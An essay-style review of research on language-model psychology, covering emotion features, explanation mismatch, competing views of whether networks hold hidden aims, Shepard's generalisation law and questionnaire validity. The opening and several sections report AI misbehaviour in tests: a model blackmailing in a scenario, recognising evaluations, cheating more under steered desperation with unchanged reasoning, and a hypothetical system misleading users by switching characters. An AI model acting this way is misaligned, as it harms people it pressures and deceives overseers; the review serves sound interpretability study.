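The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Subtracting desperation stopped both kinds of misconduct, so desperation seems to have been part of their normal cause. Adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions did not simply make the model behave worse. Intuitive psychology would have been a good guide to the effect of anger, which increased blackmail up to a point and then reduced it. When angry enough, Alex told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten with.

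The evidence for a state like a human emotion is much weaker. The directions mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the model uses the same ones for the Assistant, the user and characters in stories. A person who is angry with a colleague stays angry while the two of them discuss the weather. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly lasting record of emotion in the model by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers hid their emotions or talked about something else. The classifier did well on similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

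The model might still track the Assistant's emotions by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation when needed. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment on the study from a Stanford laboratory, says it is debatable whether emotional computations in language models can teach us about those in brains.

### When the explanation does not match the process

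Desperation could also affect the model without showing in its words. When the researchers added it in the number-summing task, the model cheated more often, but its reasoning kept the same businesslike tone.

Anthropic researchers found a clearer mismatch in 2025, when they traced how one of the company's models did mental arithmetic. The model's explanation gave the method children learn at school, which is to add the units, carry the one and then add the tens, but the tracing showed that the model had used a different method. Human writing contains many explanations of the school method and presumably none of the method the model used, so the model could have learned to explain addition as people do without learning to add that way.

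We can still say that the model added the numbers, as we can with the network that adds on a clock face. But we can't assume that its explanation describes how it added them. We can usually assume this of a pupil who describes carrying the one, although people also sometimes misreport their own reasons.

The case also shows that if a model resembles people in one process, we can infer little about whether it resembles them in another. A model can have a concept of desperation that affects its choices much as desperation affects ours, and still add numbers using a method that schools don't teach.

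### Whether anything besides the Assistant has aims

Even a complete account of the Assistant's character might not explain everything the system does. Marks and colleagues ask whether all of the system's agency comes from the Assistant. By agency they mean, roughly, preferring some outcomes, reasoning about the consequences of one's actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcomes.

One extreme view is that the network has aims of its own. People often draw it as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien, wearing a friendly mask. The network plays the Assistant because this serves its aims, and it might stop in a sufficiently unusual situation. The opposite extreme is that the network is still a simulator in janus's sense, with no aims of its own, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. On this view, post-training may alter the simulation, or add something like a filter that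 blocks sexual content, but it doesn't create a new agent.

Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility in between, in which a simple mechanism chooses which character to play. They imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character is lying, because Bob doesn't know what happened, but the system as a whole still misleads the user. Someone who looked for signs of dishonesty in Bob would find none.

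Another possibility is that the network is generating a story whose direction doesn't depend only on the assistant's character. In a novel, a helpful assistant may have become corrupt by the final chapter without ever planning to. A reader could not predict this from the assistant's present character, but might from the kind of story it is.

When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking them as a user's message, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. They take this as some evidence against the strongest versions of the shoggoth view, because the model showed no sign of pursuing anything. A supporter of that view could answer that an agent with hidden aims would have had nothing to gain from that prompt.

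The coin-flip experiment is harder to reconcile with the opposite extreme, the view that a model only predicts text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's words, the coin usually landed on the side assigned to a dice problem rather than the side assigned to a request for help with mass poisoning. The 50 versions of the experiment paired five tasks the model liked with five it disliked, and each pair appeared both ways round, so a bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the overall result. A pure text predictor should have given each side about equal odds, as the base model typically did, because an assistant's preferences don't affect how a coin lands.

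All three views can explain the result, and Marks and colleagues do not think the experiment settles the matter. If the network has aims of its own, it may have adopted the Assistant's preferences and be acting on them even when it writes the user's turns. Those who see the network as a neutral simulator can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters it plays, including the user. Those who hold the story view can say that the network has learned to predict conversations that go the way the Assistant would like.

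Changing the Assistant's character might help decide between these explanations. Researchers could instruct the model to play an assistant that hates dice problems and loves some other harmless task, then repeat the coin flip with those two tasks. If the model still favoured dice, the preference would seem to come from something other than the character. If the outcome changed to suit the new assistant, either leakage or the story view could explain it. To tell these apart, the researchers could write a user who clearly wants the opposite of what the assistant wants. Leakage should make the user's stated tastes drift towards the assistant's, whereas on the story view the user could keep their tastes and have bad luck with the coin.

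### Looking where the light is good

Nearly all the features in these studies have familiar names, perhaps partly because familiar things are easier to find. Marks and colleagues compare this problem to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. Features that a model learned from human text may be easier for people to interpret than those it developed in post-training. If so, the features that researchers understand will make models look more human than they are.

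As an invented example, suppose a model has 800 features from pre-training and 200 new ones, and researchers can interpret 60 per cent of the first group but only 10 per cent of the second. They will understand 480 old features and 20 new ones, so 96 per cent of the features they understand will come from pre-training, although only 80 per cent of all the model's features do.

The methods add to this bias in different ways. Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 English words, so they could not have found an emotion that English has no word for. Somebody has to describe a trait before a persona vector can be extracted for it. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder could have found features nobody had thought of, but they trained it on the base model's activations on pre-training text, so it was best suited to describing a post-trained model in terms of features the base model already had.

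One remedy is to train a tool called a crosscoder on the base and post-trained models together, which can pick out features that only one of them has. Wang and colleagues suggest this for models that have had longer post-training than theirs. Marks and colleagues cite two studies that found features specific to post-trained models. In one, these made up less than 1 per cent of the total, which favours the view that post-training mostly reuses features the base model already has. Many of the new features relate to behaviour that matters mainly for an assistant, such as refusing requests or answering questions about its emotions. But a small number of features can have a large effect on behaviour, and the count includes only those the method could separate out.

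Researchers can also measure how much their named features leave unexplained. In the three models Lu and colleagues studied, the main directions along which characters differed accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary replies. Much of the rest probably reflects the replies' subject matter and sentence structure, but it could also include influences on behaviour that nobody has named. Researchers could test this directly by suppressing every feature they can interpret as part of a character and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

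Researchers have looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They could also check a language model in a similar way, by looking for features that predict its decisions but are almost never active on human writing, and then testing whether people can learn to use those features to predict what it will do next.

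## Whether findings and theories about human minds hold in language models

Learning to predict a language model from features that people lack would in effect mean learning a new psychology. Findings about people would save much of that work if they also held for models, and some do. But the models learned from human writing, so a finding that holds for both people and models may still fail for other minds.

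### A law meant for every mind

A bird that has eaten one earthworm and found it good has to decide whether to eat another that looks slightly different. The psychologist Roger Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed one law for all such decisions. The probability of extending what one has learned about one thing to another falls exponentially with the psychological distance *d* between them:

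$$g(d) = e^{-d}$$

The probability is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.05 at 3, so each further step multiplies it by 0.37.

Physical measurements do not give the right distances. Red and violet light are far apart in wavelength, for example, but look fairly similar. Shepard therefore worked out the distances from behaviour. If *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that an animal gives the response it learned for *i* when it meets *j*, the strength of generalisation between the two is

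$$g_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{p_{ii}\,p_{jj}}}$$

Suppose a pigeon responds correctly to two colours with probabilities 0.8 and 0.75, and mixes them up with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Then *g* is the square root of 0.06/0.6, or about 0.32. A computer program plots all the colours on a map so that pairs the pigeon mixes up more often lie closer together.

The curve does not have to be exponential, even though the distances are themselves derived from generalisation, because the program uses only the order of the pairs, from most to least confusable. It also has only 20 coordinates to adjust when it fits the order of 45 pairs on a flat map of ten colours. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* describes the data that Shepard collected in this way as large, diverse and consistent with the law.

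Shepard also derived the law from an assumption about the world, which is that things come in kinds and each kind fills a connected region of psychological space. The bird knows that its worm belongs to some region of edible things, but not how big the region is or where it lies. Along a single dimension, a region is an interval of some length *s*. Of all the positions in which this interval covers the first worm, a fraction (*s* − *d*)/*s* also cover a second worm at distance *d*, or none if *s* is less than *d*. The bird then has to average over every possible length, giving more weight to long intervals because they are more likely to have covered the first worm at all. If it assumes nothing about the lengths except their average, 1/*μ*, the result is

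$$\frac{\int_d^\infty (s-d)\,\mu e^{-\mu s}\,ds}{\int_0^\infty s\,\mu e^{-\mu s}\,ds} = e^{-\mu d}$$

which is the law again, with *μ* setting the unit of distance. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, add that other reasonable assumptions about the lengths give nearly the same curve.

This derivation does not refer to people, brains or the Earth. Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, suggested that psychologists may have limited their science needlessly by assuming that its principles apply, at most, to the animals of one planet. He pointed out that a hawk and a ground squirrel both have a built-in rhythm of about 24 hours because the Earth turns once a day. Likewise, any creature that evolved in a world where things fall into kinds should have come to generalise in the way that suits those kinds.

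The law has held up well in living things. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extends the evidence beyond the simple shapes and colours of the early experiments. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* tested bees that had learned to find a reward near a landmark, and found that the law described how they generalised to other distances and directions from it. A general science of mind needs this kind of evidence from distantly related species, and the last common ancestor of bees and people lived more than half a billion years ago.

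*Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* points out that the original law covers only the step from one example to one new case. With several examples, their number also matters. If a small kind with 10 members lies inside a larger one with 100, and examples are drawn at random from the right kind, then a single example from among the 10 is ten times as likely if the small kind is the right one. Three such examples are a thousand times as likely. So a learner should generalise less widely as examples accumulate, and people do. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) proposes this as a possible second law of generalisation.

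### Looking for the law in artificial networks

Shepard and Kannappan built a small network with 20 inputs, which can be thought of as musical tones. Each hidden unit responded to a narrow or wide range of neighbouring tones. When they trained the network to respond to the tenth tone, its response to the others fell off exponentially on either side. However, they had made the connections to the wider units weaker by an exponential rule, so they had largely built the curve into the network. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* got an approximately exponential curve from another network, but the paper's assumptions about how that network represents stimuli match a special case of Shepard's theory.

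Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, tested the law on a network that nobody had designed to obey it. They trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to sort 3,019 photographs of animals, many of them camouflaged, into 15 classes such as owls and frogs. They measured how strongly each photograph activated its class and how far it lay from the centre of that class in the network's internal space. When they used the average position as the centre, activation rose with distance for some photographs and fell for others. For each class, they then searched for a different centre from which activation always fell with distance, and found one.

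This is weak support because they chose the centres to produce the result. Also, a curve that always falls isn't necessarily exponential. Shepard's law might well hold in artificial networks, but the test on bees is much better evidence than any of these.

### Human effects in language models

People take longer to say which of 8 and 9 is larger than which of 2 and 9, as though they were comparing positions on a line in their heads. *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories* (Shah and Varma, 2025) describes work that found this effect and two related ones in language models. The researchers looked at how similar the models' internal representations of the numbers were, rather than at response times, assuming that a pair with more similar representations would be harder to tell apart.

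Psychologists call an assumption of this kind a linking hypothesis, and the result depends on it. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn that a close match under one linking hypothesis may disappear under another. One popular linking hypothesis is that people read a word more slowly when a model assigns it a lower probability. Yet larger models do not always predict reading times better than smaller ones, and estimates taken from the middle of a network sometimes match people better than its final output. Shah and colleagues therefore think that a match in one model shows only that a match is possible. To explain the match, researchers have to compare models that differ in design or training and find which differences make it disappear.

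Other studies looked for human weaknesses in models' output. People tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, many will accept that if all flowers need water and roses need water, then roses are flowers. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models had the same bias in three kinds of reasoning task, including judging arguments like this one. Like people, the models reasoned more accurately when the logical answer was also believable.

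In 2025, Steven Lehr and colleagues tested GPT-4o for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort thought to make people bring their attitudes into line with their actions. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then gave its opinion of him, which shifted towards the essay's position. That shift by itself could be continuation of the text so far, as with the effect of commitment in the persuasion experiments. But as in people, the shift was larger when the prompt let the model choose which essay to write. Continuation alone doesn't explain this as easily, though a model could have learned from human writing that people stand by what they chose freely. The experiment gives no reason to think that the model felt discomfort.

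People sometimes do worse when they think a task through. For example, after seeing strings of letters that follow hidden rules, they often judge new strings better by feel than by trying to state the rules. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six tasks in which deliberation harms people. Reasoning in words before answering made the models worse at three of them. On the letter strings, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length, was about 36 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. In the other three tasks, reasoning left the models no worse or helped them. One explanation is that some of the human difficulties come from limits that models do not share. For example, a person comparing several flats may lose track of some facts in a long list, while a model has the whole list in its context.

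When a human remedy works on a model, it may work for a different reason. Sohail and colleagues had models predict the employer's next move before deciding whether to work or shirk, which should help by making them think about their opponent. Every model's payoff rose. Gemini 2.0 Flash's went from 14.2 to 22.4, and that of DeepSeek's model went from 18.0 to 25.1. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were significantly worse. Across the human and model groups, players who switched between working and shirking more often also earned more. So the instruction may have helped these two models mainly by making them less predictable, although the payoffs alone would suggest that they had learned to predict the employer.

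### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing

A score from a personality test is even harder to interpret. Suppose one item is "I often talk to strangers". A person who agrees is probably outgoing, but an assistant talks to strangers all day, whatever its character. If *η* is how outgoing somebody is compared with the average, their answer to the item is roughly

$$x = \tau + \lambda\,\eta$$

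where *λ* is how strongly the answer depends on the trait and *τ* is the answer of someone with an average amount of it. With invented numbers, let *λ* be 1 for everyone on a five-point scale, and let *τ* be 2.5 for people and 4.5 for assistants. An assistant that is no more outgoing than average will then score 4.5, the same as a person who is two points above average.

Measurement invariance is the requirement that a test measure the same thing in the same way in both groups, here people and language models. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, divides it into three steps. The same items must belong together in both groups, and each item must have the same loading (*λ*, how strongly answers depend on the trait) and the same intercept (*τ*, the expected answer when the trait score is zero). For answers on a scale of agreement,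 the last step concerns the points at which respondents move from one answer to the next. Researchers need all three before they can say that models have more or less of a trait than people.

Models seem to fail at the first step. Lin reports that Peereboom and colleagues found in 2025 that models' answers to personality questionnaires grouped mainly by the direction in which the items were scored, not by the intended traits. For example, "I am talkative" counts towards being outgoing and "I am quiet" counts against it, so a person who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. A respondent that tends to agree with everything will agree with both, and Sühr and colleagues found models that agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert".

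This is compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that models' scores on different traits correlate much as people's do. They compared total scores for each trait, which can correlate as they do in people even if the items that make up each total do not belong together. But it does weaken any comparison of averages. Eight assistants scored below the human average on a questionnaire about whether the world is good and safe. They may have had a gloomier view of the world, or they may have read the items differently.

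Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, adds that well-known questionnaires appear word for word on the web, so a model may recognise them. Small changes in layout can also affect the results. GPT models that seemed to prefer saving more lives reversed many of their moral preferences when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Lin recommends redefining psychological concepts for computational systems, keeping each concept's role in the theory but not its human details, much as Cappelen and Dever propose for theories of meaning. To measure how outgoing an assistant is, for example, researchers might count how often it asks questions it didn't have to ask, then check whether this predicts anything else it does.

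### Training a model on psychology experiments

Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model directly to behave like people, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They claimed that the resulting model, Centaur, could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies. They reworded each one slightly, in a way that greatly changed its meaning. In one, a man cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and in the new version he does it "to shave him". They had 374 Americans rate either the old or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to Centaur and three other models.

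| | Average change after rewording | Correlation between old and new ratings | Correlation with people, old scenarios | Correlation with people, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

All four models agreed with people almost perfectly on the old scenarios but much less on the new ones, where Centaur did no better than the Llama model it was based on. People's rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, but GPT-4o mini gave both nearly the highest possible rating.

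Noise in the human ratings can't explain this. Individual ratings of a new scenario typically varied by about 2.2 points, but with roughly 187 people in each group, the average is accurate to about 0.16. The scenarios may explain some of it. In one, a person closes a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in, and a model might mistake "mosquito" for an error, although the instructions said strange wording was not an error. People seem to have misread some scenarios too, since on average they approved of helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. All four models are old and answered without reasoning first, so current assistants may do much better.

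Shepard's law helps to explain what went wrong. The law describes how quickly generalisation falls with distance, but each mind has its own distances. If "to shame him" and "to shave him" were 2 units apart for a person and 0.2 apart for a model (these distances are invented), the person should carry over about 0.14 from one to the other and the model about 0.82. Both would obey the same law but give quite different ratings. Schröder and colleagues similarly argue that language models generalise to similar wording and not to similar meaning. That is too strong for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings moved about half as far as people's. Still, a difference in distances shows how a general law could be true of models while particular findings about people are not.

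Critics also doubt that Centaur would be a theory of the mind even if its predictions were right. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that it lacks the limits of human thinking, so it can behave in ways no person could, and that nobody knows how to derive a psychological theory from it. Its training is a more basic problem for the question of general laws, because a model trained to give people's answers in 160 experiments would agree with people whether or not those answers reflected anything about other minds.

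### A structure proposed for brains

In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains a global workspace. In his theory, many specialised processes, such as recognising faces or planning movements, run separately and compete to put information into the workspace, where it becomes available to all the others. Some scientists think this makes the information conscious. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported signs of such a workspace in a language model.

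How surprising this is depends on which part of the theory the signs fit. The layers of a language model all update the same lists of numbers, so information that one layer writes is available to later layers by design. The theory also says that the workspace has little room and that information has to compete for it, which nothing in the design of a language model obviously requires. The likeness to the theory would be much more interesting if a model passed only a few items at a time to many different processes, and if removing an item disrupted all of those processes together.

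### Why a copy is weak evidence

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented evidence from several hundred societies that certain rules about marriage and descent tend to occur together. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had arrived at those rules independently. Societies borrow customs from their neighbours and inherit them from common ancestors, so a hundred societies with the same pair of customs might amount to only a few independent cases. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

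Language models have it in an extreme form. They learned from much the same text, and many learned from one another's output. If *n* cases all correlate with each other to the degree *ρ*, then for estimating an average they are worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty language models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Five distantly related species with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 3.6.

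If a model learned a human habit from human text, that habit is a homology, so it is evidence only about its source. To show that a habit suits minds in general, we need analogies, which arise independently. Shepard's hawk and squirrel are a poor example of analogy because both inherited much of their internal clock from a common ancestor. Testing more language models to confirm a human regularity is also a little like testing more pieces of jade from only one of the two minerals called jade.

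The more likely a model was to show an effect without any general law, the weaker the evidence the effect provides for one. Suppose a proposed law has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a mind would have a 95 per cent chance of showing the effect if it were. If a language model would have an 80 per cent chance of showing the effect even if the law were false, because it copies people, then finding it there raises the law's probability only to 54 per cent. If a bee would have a 30 per cent chance of showing it without the law, finding it in bees raises the probability to 76 per cent.

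The findings differ a great deal in how easily a model could have got them from text.

| Finding | What human text or training data supplies | How easily text alone could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur's match with people in known experiments | The responses themselves | Almost certainly |
| Ratings of familiar moral scenarios | Similar scenarios, with people's verdicts | Very easily |
| Answers to personality questionnaires | The items, and people's descriptions of themselves | Very easily |
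| Accepting bad arguments for believable conclusions | Many true statements, and many people arguing badly for them | Easily |
| Attitudes that shift more after a free choice | People defending what they chose | Fairly easily |
| Similar representations of nearby numbers | Nearby numbers in similar sentences, but no response times | Fairly easily, though nobody wrote the effect down |
| Doing worse at letter strings after reasoning in words | Little that would teach a model to fail in this way | With difficulty |
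| A workspace with limited room | Articles about the theory, which would teach a model only to describe one | With great difficulty |

The ranking is a matter of judgement. Findings near the bottom of the table are more worth pursuing because imitation is a poor explanation for them, but a low place does not make a finding evidence for a general law. For example, reasoning in words may harm both people and models because some patterns are hard to put into words, which would be a fact about those patterns and the language that people and models share. Similarly, a workspace might come from the design of the network.

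### A test without human text

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it provides an independent case for chess concepts, but chess doesn't require much generalisation about kinds of things. To test Shepard's law in a similarly independent way, researchers could simulate an animal that forages among objects with several measurable features. Some kinds of object would feed it and others would poison it, and it would learn only from what happened when it ate them. The researchers would use half of its confusions between objects to work out its psychological distances. Then they would let it eat one object of a new kind and measure how its willingness to eat other objects fell with their distance from that one.

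The derivation also predicts when the law should fail. If every kind had the same length, say 2, rather than varying widely in size, a learner that had discovered this would know that an interval covering the first object also covers one at distance *d* with probability 1 − *d*/2. Its willingness to generalize should then fall in a straight line as *d* increases.

| Distance | Kinds of many sizes | Every kind of length 2 |
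|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

If the simulated animal followed the first curve in the first world and the second curve in the second, that would be strong evidence for Shepard's explanation. The law would then have weak generality, since it would apply to any learner but give different curves for different worlds. If the curve were exponential in both worlds, it would need a different explanation. One can also derive an exponential curve from a few properties that any sensible scale of perception must have, without assuming that things come in kinds.

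Effects that involve language need a different test, because a learner trained without text can't judge arguments about roses. Researchers could use artificial text, as Andreas did with his encyclopedia, but make all the imaginary authors reason perfectly. These authors would state true facts but never accept a bad argument, even for a believable conclusion. If a model trained only on their writing still accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions, it could not have copied the bias from its training text.
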